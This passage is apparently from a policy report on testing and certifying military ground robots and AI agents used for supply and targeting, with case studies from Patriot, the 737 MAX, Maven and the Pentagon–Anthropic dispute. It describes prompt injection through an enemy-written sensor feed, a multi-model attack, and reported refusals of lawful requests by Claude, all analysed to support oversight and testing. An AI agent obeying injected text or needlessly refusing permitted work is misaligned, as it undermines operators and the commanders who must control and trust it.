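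Armed robots may also be appearing in larger groups. In November 2026, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed Russian claims that Ukraine had used 28 armed robots against positions near the town. Russian sources may have reasons to exaggerate the assault, and the count needs confirmation from the units involved.

### How a carrier becomes an armed platform

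Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots for 2026 by the summer, the overwhelming majority of them carriers for logistics, followed by engineering and then combat models, according to its *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). A robot's contract category does not fix its later use, because many carriers have mounts that accept other equipment.

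Poritskyi told NV that units began asking for gun turrets after Russian forces started ambushing unarmed robots. The TERMIT carrier went through a similar change. Its first versions were remote-controlled carts, according to Mezha's *Military robots have gone through hundreds of changes*. Soldiers added a flight controller, a small computer used in drones, so that they could see the cart's position and condition. At the army's request, Tencore then developed a module that lets the robot carry and lay 20 anti-tank mines. It also adapted the robot to take turrets for machine guns and grenade launchers.

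Another armed robot, the ShaRys, combines one company's wheeled platform, the Lys, with another company's gun turret, the ShaBlya. The companies began working together after soldiers had used the turret in 2022. Such a combination can create faults that neither maker would find alone. For example, the platform may be stable when carrying water cans but tip when the gun fires sideways on a slope.

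A vehicle's role can also change in the other direction. Soldiers asked the maker of the tracked Vepr for a way to carry logs, and it supplied a trailer, which they later used to evacuate wounded comrades. A trailer for logs does not need a stretcher mount or a limit on jolting. If the maker had approved it only for cargo, the evacuations were outside its operating envelope, even though they succeeded.

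Some of these changes happen in workshops near the front, and the manufacturer may not be involved. A company commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade told Mezha that no ground robot is ready for combat straight from the factory. His soldiers refit and test each one, then pass the results to the maker. They also overload the robots on purpose, putting 200 kg on one rated for 150 kg. These stress tests are useful, but an outside assessor would see the results only if someone wrote them down.

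### More than 500 changes to one robot

Tencore at first changed the TERMIT every day, but later introduced changes in batches of 30 to 35. Its director told Mezha that the newest version differed from the first prototype in more than 500 ways, including materials, software and the fitting of combat modules, and that the company was working on replacing the entire chassis. Making 500 changes in batches of that size would have taken about 15 updates, any of which could have invalidated earlier test results.

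Other robots have also changed greatly. The maker of the Teslya, a six-wheeled carrier, fitted stronger motors and a bigger battery, increasing its range under full load from 12 to 40 km. The new version can reach places where nobody had tested the old one, and it may lose its radio link much farther from its operator.

An external assessor should ask for the version number beside every mission in the record. The 112,000 missions cover many designs, so without version numbers a fault in Tencore's latest update could go unnoticed among thousands of successful runs by older robots. If DELTA stored the version, analysts could compare missions before and after each update.

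### The Droid TW 12.7

The Ukrainian arms exporter Spetstechnoexport lists the remotely operated Droid TW 12.7 with a top speed of 7 km/h and a Browning heavy machine gun with a maximum range of 1 km (*Droid TW-12.7*). In December 2025, one of these robots waited beside a road in thick fog, with its operator more than a kilometre away. When a Russian armoured vehicle appeared on the monitor, the operator opened fire and killed the driver, Poritskyi told NV.

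DevDroid's target-detection system uses three cameras, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. A daytime camera detects soldiers up to 1,000 metres away, and a wide-angle camera shows the area in front of the robot. A thermal camera detects people up to 600 or 700 metres away, depending on the weather. By these figures, the gun can reach at least 300 metres farther at night than the thermal camera can detect a person. UNN gives longer detection ranges, 1.5 km by day and 1 km by night, so an assessor would need to measure the ranges on the particular robot.

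The learned part of the system was trained on a large volume of combat footage. Besides the movement setting, the robot has a setting that Poritskyi says detects people but BGR said looks for enemy soldiers. A detector trained to find people may treat a farmer and a soldier alike, leaving the operator to tell them apart.

The detector's movement setting will probably produce many false alarms on a windy day, and it could miss a soldier who lies still. The people setting should ignore moving branches but may miss a soldier under a thermal blanket. Poritskyi told NV that the robot may stand in one position for two or three days while the turret sweeps its sector, and that the operator need not watch continuously, so there may be nobody looking at the screen when the detector misses someone. A test team should therefore have operators rely on the alerts for a whole shift, rather than ask them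 to watch for a target they know is coming.

An armed Ukrainian ground robot defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones overhead spotted enemy movement and sent targeting data to its operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The episode is good evidence that the gun, tracks and radio link can last for weeks with maintenance, but weak evidence that the robot's own detector works, because the drones may have found most of the targets first.

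The exporter also advertises "AI-assisted automatic targeting", and UNN reports that optional equipment can detect, recognise and track targets autonomously. Automatic tracking is different from automatic firing, and in the engagements Poritskyi described, the operator decided to fire. Two robots with the same name may carry different equipment, so an assessor cannot tell from the name which functions a robot has.

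### What codification checks

Ukraine's defence ministry calls its approval of a model for service "codification". Strictly, codification means cataloguing a model under a NATO system, with a stock number that lets units identify and order it, but the ministry combines this step with authorisation for operational use. It codified the Droid TW 12.7 in December 2024, according to Hlushchenko (2024) in *Ukraine's Defence Ministry approves Droid robotic combat system with machine gun*.

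Ukraine's Ministry of Defence based its approval of the Droid TW 12.7 on the robot's having demonstrated its reliability during combat testing, according to its announcement, *The Ministry of Defence has codified the Droid TW 12.7*. Reliability could mean that the tracks and gun kept working. It does not establish how often the detector misses a person or whether the gun stays unpowered when it should. An assessor would need the trial reports to determine this, including the number of trials and the software version.

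Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, also regularly tests ground robots in conditions as close as possible to combat, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). The stated purpose is to help developers find weaknesses and improve their products. An outsider would still want to know which weaknesses were serious enough to stop a model from entering service.

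More than 270 companies were developing ground robots by the start of 2026, and the ministry had codified over 70 systems, according to NV. The ministry codified another 67 models in the first half of the year, bringing the total to about 140 if it withdrew none. If BGR's count of about 550 models is right, roughly three quarters had not been codified, although some of those may never have gone beyond prototypes.

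An armed version of a ground robot can receive its own approval. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ukraine's ground robot fleet expands* that it had authorised the Zmiy Droid 12.7, a joint product of two companies, as a strike and reconnaissance system in its own right. Separate approval lets assessors examine the new role before the factory ships the robot. They may never get that chance if a brigade bolts a turret to an approved carrier in its own workshop.

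The ministry has also begun to write more of the requirements itself. By September 2026, its procurement agency had announced a first tender for ground robots based on the ministry's technical and tactical specifications. If those specifications include a mode table, an external assessor will for the first time be able to check competing makers' robots against the same document.

### People still make most of the changes

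Most Ukrainian ground robots are remotely operated. Bidochko, in her August study, calls them "slow and remotely controlled", and in September she cited an estimate by the chief executive of the Ukrainian company Ark Robotics that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. Most of the robots described as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. Even when the Lava regiment's robot made its long drive without operator intervention, soldiers had chosen its task before it left.

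The Ukrainian record therefore shows role change at scale, but mostly not autonomous role change, because people decide to fit a turret, load a casualty or open fire. It shows directly how quickly a carrier can be armed and how often its design changes. Because the thousands of supply runs were under remote control, they cannot show whether software would enter Engage at the right moment.

Ukraine's stated aim is to automate most processes while a human operator always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate, according to *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*. Jamming makes it harder for an operator to control movement. Supply routes now extend 15 to 20 km through the area under fire, Bidochko writes, and Russia has fielded equipment that disrupts the satellite links many robots depend on. Makers are responding with functions that let a robot continue or return when it loses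 contact. As these functions spread, records of earlier missions will become a less reliable guide to how the robots behave when nobody is controlling them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The inquiries into two accidents in Iraq and Kuwait explain in detail how a mistaken classification can lead to an attack, something a count of completed missions cannot show. The weapon in both was Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It had no components trained by machine learning, so the causes lay in hand-written rules, missing data and the way people used the system.

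On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence summarised its inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). According to the summary, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The aircraft appeared on their screen to be heading straight for them.

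The classification criteria were too broad. They covered the flight paths of many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The board of inquiry concluded that narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have made the mistake less likely. In a mode table, the classification would be part of a guard, because once the system labelled the track as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire in self-defence under rules that would not have applied to an ordinary aircraft.

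Electronic identification should have prevented this. Military aircraft carry a transponder that replies to coded radio signals, a system known as identification friend or foe. The battery sent a signal in an encrypted mode, and the Tornado did not reply. The board thought a power failure in the aircraft's equipment was the most likely reason. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted mode because nobody had loaded the codes, but loading them would not have helped if the Tornado's transponder had lost all power.

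The battery was also operating autonomously, which in air defence means separately from its battalion headquarters, not that the machine decides when to fire. The crew launched the missile. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relayed messages through another battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. A headquarters with that picture might have recognised the Tornado.

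The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats, with too little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minimum delay before firing could have forced them to wait, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay might have killed them.

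A second shootdown followed on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the launchers were on standby when an officer ordered them to "ready". The order was meant to prepare them, but the system was in automatic firing mode and fired once they became ready. By this account, people caused the attack through a transition they thought was harmless. Testing either the ready state or automatic firing alone would not necessarily have revealed the danger of combining them.

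The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report summary published in 2005. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A trial in which nearly every track is an enemy missile can measure how well the system hits missiles, but not how often it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile when thousands are flying.

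The board noted that electronic identification, which was part of the problem, had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. More trials would not have helped with this fault, since the armed forces already knew about it. An assessor who reads only the latest test report could miss such a fault, so it is worth asking for a list of all known defects that remain open and why. The board also recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, the displays and operator training.

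### The 737 MAX and a function that grew

The Boeing 737 MAX is a civil comparison about which outsiders can get more information. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

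Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. It would act only if the aircraft had both a steep angle to the airflow and a high load from turning, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, Boeing extended the function to low-speed flight during development. It removed the condition on the turning load, which was unsuitable at low speed, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. After these changes, a false reading from a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

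This resembles a change of role in a military robot. The function kept its name and most of its purpose, but it operated in a new part of the flight envelope and could do much more harm there, so evidence about the early version could not establish that the later one was safe.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a panel of its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. The resulting *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Separate groups received fragments of information about MCAS, which made its significance hard to recognise. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing and did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether that work was adequate.

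The review concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, because it used the stabiliser in a new way. One or two engineers with the whole description might therefore have achieved more than a large team with parts of it. Assessors of a robot with a newly fitted turret face the same risk if the files on the vehicle, the gun and the targeting software go to three different offices.

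The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser's movement in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading that could cause it. In the accidents, that reading also set off several warnings, including a vibrating control column, and the pilots had to find the cause while dealing with these warnings. Pilots in the simulator could concentrate on the stabiliser. A test team should therefore provoke a failure at its source, for instance by putting mud on a robot's sensor, and let all the consequences follow.

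The review recommended that regulators assess changes from the top down, considering the whole aircraft. This takes more work than checking only the parts that a manufacturer lists as changed. Fully reassessing a robot after each of 500 changes would be impractical, but it would be sensible to do so after any change that lets a function act in a new mode or gives it more power to do harm.

### Faults that cause no accident

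Investigators can establish an actual causal chain, which is very difficult to do by other means. They know that the Tornado gave no reply, that the battery lacked a link to headquarters and that the crew had about a minute, and they can work out which of these conditions, if changed, would probably have saved the aircraft. A test team would have had to think of that combination in advance. However, the chain is specific to one version of the system and one place, and it is much harder to reconstruct when the decisive step happened inside a learned component. Investigators could read Patriot's classification criteria. If a trained network had labelled the Tornado, they could have rerun it on the recorded data, provided somebody had kept both, but the result might not have told them why it erred.

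An accident does not show how often the same fault occurs without causing one. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same failure on another flight. Its crew switched off the electric control of the stabiliser and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log did not mention that the control column had vibrated or that they had switched off the electric control, so the next crew took over an aircraft with a dangerous fault that had been only partly described.

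Even when investigators know of every accident, the accident rate depends on what they divide by. In the 2003 war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles, so 2 of the 11 targets, or 18 percent, were friendly. The same two losses come to about 1 per 20,000 coalition sorties, though many of those sorties never went near a battery. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone. A pilot would care most about the risk per flight, while an officer writing the rules for firing should worry about the share of targets that were friendly.

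Analysts have to add their own assumptions to estimate future accidents. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA calculated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the fault. This figure depended on a guess about how many crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

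Better records of harmless faults would reduce the guesswork. A robot could log every attempted mode change, including those a guard blocked, with the software version and the operator's response. DELTA already collects reports from hundreds of units and could store these logs. But it awards points for completed missions, so operators have little reason to report that they stopped a gun from powering up at the wrong moment.

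## Command software that serves both supply and targeting

Command software can switch from supply to targeting with no visible change of equipment, for instance when someone connects another data source or gives the software another tool. An assessor has to find out which data and tools the software can access and who can add more.

### Ammunition and targets in Maven

The American company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines data from many military systems on one map. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes it as a targeting system that the armed forces now also use for logistics problems around the world. By March 2026, the armed forces were using it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

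The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, publicly demonstrated the targeting functions that month. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that a few mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a detection and moved it into a workflow. The software then proposed courses of action and helped users choose the best asset to attack the target. Users could act on that choice in the same system.

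Payne and Tan (2026), two logistics officers at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, describe a supply function in *From Reactive to Proactive*. Their headquarters needed to know how much artillery ammunition its units had left, and staff had to collect the figures by hand. Planners built their own tool inside Maven to plot ammunition on hand against expected use. Palantir's engineers then linked it to the system that manages artillery fire missions. The link was unstable in an exercise in May 2025 but held throughout the next one, in August.

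Supply and targeting already share data. Logisticians use the firing records to plan resupply, and the corps needs the ammunition count to decide which targets to attack. Soldiers at the guns enter the type and number of rounds by hand, so a typing error could make a full battery look empty and get it dropped from a strike plan. Payne and Tan also acknowledge that their forecast wrongly assumes that every unit fires its full allowance each day and that every resupply mission succeeds. A logistician can allow for those errors when ordering shells, but an officer choosing targets from the same chart may not know about them.

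The corps plans to connect supply and targeting more closely. It manages targets from identification to execution in a Maven application called Target Workbench. Its logisticians want to add tables to the application showing the munitions each target requires, so that they can see demand before units fire.

Users can build tools in Maven with little or no code, so it can gain functions without a new release from Palantir. An assessor's list of those functions could be out of date within a week. In early 2026 the Army was preparing a course for people who build these tools, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026).

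In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. In the memo, he promised rigorous testing and clear accountability. A former senior defence official suggested in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that the new status could in theory lead the military to do its targeting directly in Maven. This would change the role of the software, which until now has proposed targets for people to review, without changing its name.

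### Agent Network

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (DOW), launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. It lists battle management, decision support and targeting as uses but not logistics, although the "operational systems" may well hold supply data. The documents therefore show that Maven serves both supply and targeting, but they show only the targeting role for Agent Network.

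The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight. That promise may be hard to keep. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme, quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs was a major challenge. Just Security notes that it is also unclear how the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy apply to agents that propose courses of action.

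### Eight assumptions behind the usual tests

Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in agents used for military command. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. Each practice had to show what testers examine, at which stage and against which criterion. The researchers then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each method relies on. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists and looked for useful methods in fields such as aviation, medicine and finance.

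They found eight assumptions, which they put in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | An agent constructs its own series of steps, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | An agent chooses which sources to query as it works |
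| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | Users can add tools, data and other agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences grow |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory fills up and alters its behaviour under the same version number |
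| Stability | The objective stays fixed | An agent sets subgoals and may reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified beforehand |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can intervene in time | An agent is opaque, changes in service and can act faster than people can check |

In one of the study's invented scenarios, the first assumption fails. An agent tracks units across a theatre of war, partly through logistics feeds, and proposes new tasks for them. It first proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, then proposes moving the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as "reassign a unit" and might test only the first. The same function has made both a supply decision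 and a combat decision, with no transition between them to inspect.

In another scenario, a planning agent delegates work to three others, which model supply, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but they assume different positions and timetables. The strike plan might, for example, use launchers that the supply plan cannot refuel until the next day. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict, and the staff officers who might once have noticed it no longer have to talk to each other. Combining parts can also create security problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone.

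The assumption that repeated trials are independent is easier to meet than it appears from the table. If testers restore the same memory before every run, separate runs can count as independent trials, and the zero-failure rule works as it does for a vehicle, although the result applies only to software starting from that memory. Errors still build up within a run. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, about 40 percent of runs will contain a mistake.

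### Ten claims in place of one

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument connecting them. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part when the system is an agent, because the system in use may no longer resemble the one that passed the tests. They propose ten limited claims that an assurance case could try to support. The first three in the table concern specifiability, the next three stability and the last four composability.

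| Claim | Evidence testers could gather | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded role and context | Trials sampled from declared operating conditions, as in tests of automated cars | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Reviews of each step and tool call | People are slow, and AI judges make mistakes |
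| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | Attempts to make forbidden tool calls | A mission goal in ordinary language is hard to turn into a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting memory | Good averages can hide local instability |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and changes to one memory item at a time | Few systems record where each item came from |
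| Corrections reach everything that relied on the wrong information in time | A planted error that testers later correct | Harm may occur before every copy changes |
| The whole assembly earns the confidence that its parts earned | The same scenarios with agents arranged differently | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
| Testers can observe what agents pass to each other | Deliberately altered messages | Free text has no complete specification |
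| They can trace failures and predict how errors spread | Planted faults | A message can have the right form and still be wrong |
| They can detect behaviour that only the group produces | Monitoring of tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The researchers conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim about how a whole system will behave. They think testers could support four narrower claims if the methods mature: that an agent stays within a bounded mission, that testers can judge its whole course of action, that software blocks forbidden actions, and that variation between runs stays within a measured range. Some of the evidence has to come from using the system in service, so approval should expire under stated conditions, and someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

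None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues identify the problem but leave assessing it for later, because that requires experiments with human operators and a measured baseline for the system. Yet the official promise that commanders remain in charge of Agent Network assumes that they can supervise it. If such a system offered one option every 30 seconds, an officer on an eight-hour shift would face 960 decisions. A 99 percent approval rate could mean that the options were good or that the officer had stopped reading them. Testers could distinguish the two by planting some wrong options and counting how many the officer rejects.

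The study draws on public documents and on interviews, mostly with people the researchers already knew. The researchers did not test a fielded agent, so their findings show where the reasoning from test results to actual use is weak, but not how often an agent fails. Secret programmes may have closed some of the gaps.

### A fuel planner gets a strike tool

Suppose an agent plans fuel deliveries for a brigade. Its four tools let it read fuel stocks, read a road map, see which tankers are free and draft a delivery order for a supply officer to sign. Testers have run it 299 times without a bad plan. The brigade then connects a drone's sensor feed so that the agent can avoid roads the enemy is watching, and a strike-planning tool so that it can propose attacks on whatever is blocking a convoy.

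With four tools, there are about 1 million possible sequences for a plan of ten tool calls. With six tools, counting the feed as one, there are about 60 million, and more than 98 percent of those use at least one of the new tools. The agent would never try most of them, but the earlier trials cannot show which sequences it will try.

| Earlier test result | After the brigade adds the feed and the strike tool |
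|---|---|
| The fuel calculator adds up litres correctly | Keep, if it is separate software that nobody has changed |
| No delivery order goes out without an officer's signature | Keep, if the check is outside the model and unchanged |
| The agent planned enough fuel in 299 trials | Repeat, because the feed may alter its plans |
| The agent ignored instructions hidden in stock reports | Repeat, with instructions hidden in the feed |
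| Plans varied little from run to run | Repeat |
| Supply officers noticed bad plans | Repeat, because the mistakes may be different |

The fourth row matters because a language model can treat text it retrieves as an instruction. If the sensor feed includes intercepted messages, the enemy can write some of the model's input.

Earlier results don't show whether the agent can tell a military target from a farm, because it never had to. Adding a strike tool may also change how the agent handles supply tasks. The goal "deliver the fuel by noon" was harmless when the agent could only take a detour around a blocked road, but with a strike tool, the fastest plan may be to attack the roadblock.

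### Permissions as a mode boundary

The designers can recover much of the lost evidence by giving the agent two modes with separate permissions. A gateway, a small conventional program between the model and its tools, enforces these permissions.

| Tool or data | Supply mode | Strike-planning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel stocks | Read | Blocked |
| Free tankers | Read | Blocked |
| Road map | Read | Read |
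| Delivery orders | Draft | Blocked |
| List of open and closed roads | Read | Read |
| Raw sensor feed | Blocked | Read |
| Strike-planning tool | Blocked | Draft, for a commander to approve |
| Memory from the other mode | Blocked | Blocked |

The agent still needs data on which roads are dangerous when it plans deliveries, so staff turn the feed into a list of open and closed roads. The guard for entering strike-planning mode requires a commander's authorisation and a new session with an empty memory.

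An outside assessor can easily check this boundary. The assessor tests each of the table's 16 permissions in both modes by sending requests straight to the gateway, without involving the model. If the gateway blocks the strike tool in supply mode and there is no other way to reach the tool, the agent cannot use it in that mode, however the model behaves. The result still holds if the model is replaced, provided that the gateway and permissions stay the same. Richard and colleagues describe rules of this kind, which a checker applies when a model's output becomes a tool call.

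The old fuel trials also regain most of their value. Testers need new trials with closed roads, but they can keep the test of hidden instructions because the enemy cannot hide instructions in a list that contains only "open" and "closed".

The gateway controls the agent's tools, but the agent can also affect targeting through what it writes. In supply mode, it might leave a note in a shared folder, where a second agent with access to the strike tool could read it. The assessor therefore needs a list of every person and program that receives the agent's output. On a platform where users build their own applications, somebody must also record each change to the permissions, and the assessor must compare the permissions table in use with the one that testers checked.

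Blocking the raw feed is also more convincing than trying to detect its influence afterwards. A language model may give different answers to identical inputs, so comparing two runs, as in the howitzer example, would prove little. The assessor would have to compare many runs of each kind.

Strict separation would prevent the link that Payne and Tan want between the target list and the ammunition forecast. A narrower permission could let the type and number of rounds through while blocking the target's location and description.

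### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers may also want a say in the role of their models. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Officials had 180 days to put this wording into every contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026).

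Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, summarises the department's argument that commanders could not be certain the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

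The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no "articulable basis" for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

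On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considers authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applies to the company's actions regardless of its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

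The judges were interpreting two statutes, and neither ruling settles whether Claude could select targets reliably. That would take trials in the targeting role.

### What a supplier can know after delivery

Suppose someone asks the model behind the fuel agent which of five sites has the most vehicles and when the crews rest. A supply planner might ask this in order to schedule a delivery, and a strike planner in order to schedule an attack. The model's supplier could not tell the two requests apart, even with a copy of every request. A list of the tools connected to the model would be more informative, though the customer could give the strike tool a neutral name. If the customer runs the model on its own secret network, the supplier may see neither the requests nor the list.

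Restrictions trained into a model have the same weakness. The model might answer the question for a strike planner who called the sites friendly, but refuse a medic whose harmless request mentioned casualties. Testers can measure such refusals by applying the zero-failure rule to varied lawful requests. They need to repeat the test in each mode, because a model that never refuses to plan a delivery may refuse a request that involves a strike.

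A contract term against fully autonomous weapons is hard to verify from the model alone, because the decisive step may take place outside it. In the six-mode vehicle, a confirmation flag determined whether the weapon was fully autonomous. If a supplier's model ranked the targets for that vehicle, a soldier could clear the flag and breach the term without changing any request to the model. A term allowing "any lawful use" is no easier to verify, because a supplier usually cannot establish the facts that make an attack lawful.

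Both sides could check a contract term more easily if it were written as permissions. The contract could, for example, require that the model's output reach a weapon only through a gateway that records a named person's approval of each target. A state test office could inspect the gateway and its logs, then tell the supplier only whether the customer had complied. The logs would prove that somebody had approved each target, but not that they had looked at it. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require some of these records by making autonomous weapons log target selection data and logic, but its passage was uncertain.

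The government also needs to check whether the supplier has altered the model since the tests. If the government holds a copy, its testers can compute the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the tested version. Only testing, however, can find restrictions that were in the model from the start. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the testers have to trust the supplier or regularly repeat a fixed set of requests and look for changes in the responses.

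The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A government-owned gateway would be compatible with this rule, even if it sent reports to the supplier. But a supplier that learned of a breach could not switch off the model. It could only complain, sue or decline to renew the contract, while the model stayed in use.

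## Certifying learned components from outside

A government that holds its own copy of a model can confirm that nobody has altered the model, but not that it was fit for its task to begin with. For safety-critical software, a certifier often makes that judgement. Civil aviation has decades of experience certifying such software, and its regulators are now trying to extend their methods to learned components. Their rules do not bind the maker of a tracked carrier armed with a machine gun, but military certifiers borrow from them.

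### Tracing and coverage in DO-178C

American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. It has five levels, set by the harm a failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and level E covers software with no effect on safety.

Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. In the six-mode vehicle, the guard on the transition from Track to Engage might take four lines:

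```
if requested and authorised and rack_empty:
    mode = ENGAGE
else:
    mode = TRACK
```

A certifier can read the requirement, find these lines of code and confirm that they match it. Tracing code back to requirements is just as useful, because code that matches no requirement may do something nobody asked for.

At level C, the tests must also run every statement in the code at least once. Level B requires them to take every branch as well, so they must include a case where the vehicle enters Engage and one where it stays in Track. At level A, developers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test is missing or the code has no requirement behind it.

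### Why both checks fail for a trained network

The vehicle's detector also runs on ordinary code, perhaps a few hundred lines that multiply pixel values by weights and add up the results. A certifier can trace and test those lines, but they would be the same in a network that recognises cats. Whether the detector can tell a soldier from a fence post depends on the weights, which may be several million numbers produced by training.

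None of those numbers individually corresponds to a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, states that the machine itself develops the low-level design, which people cannot trace directly to what the function needs.

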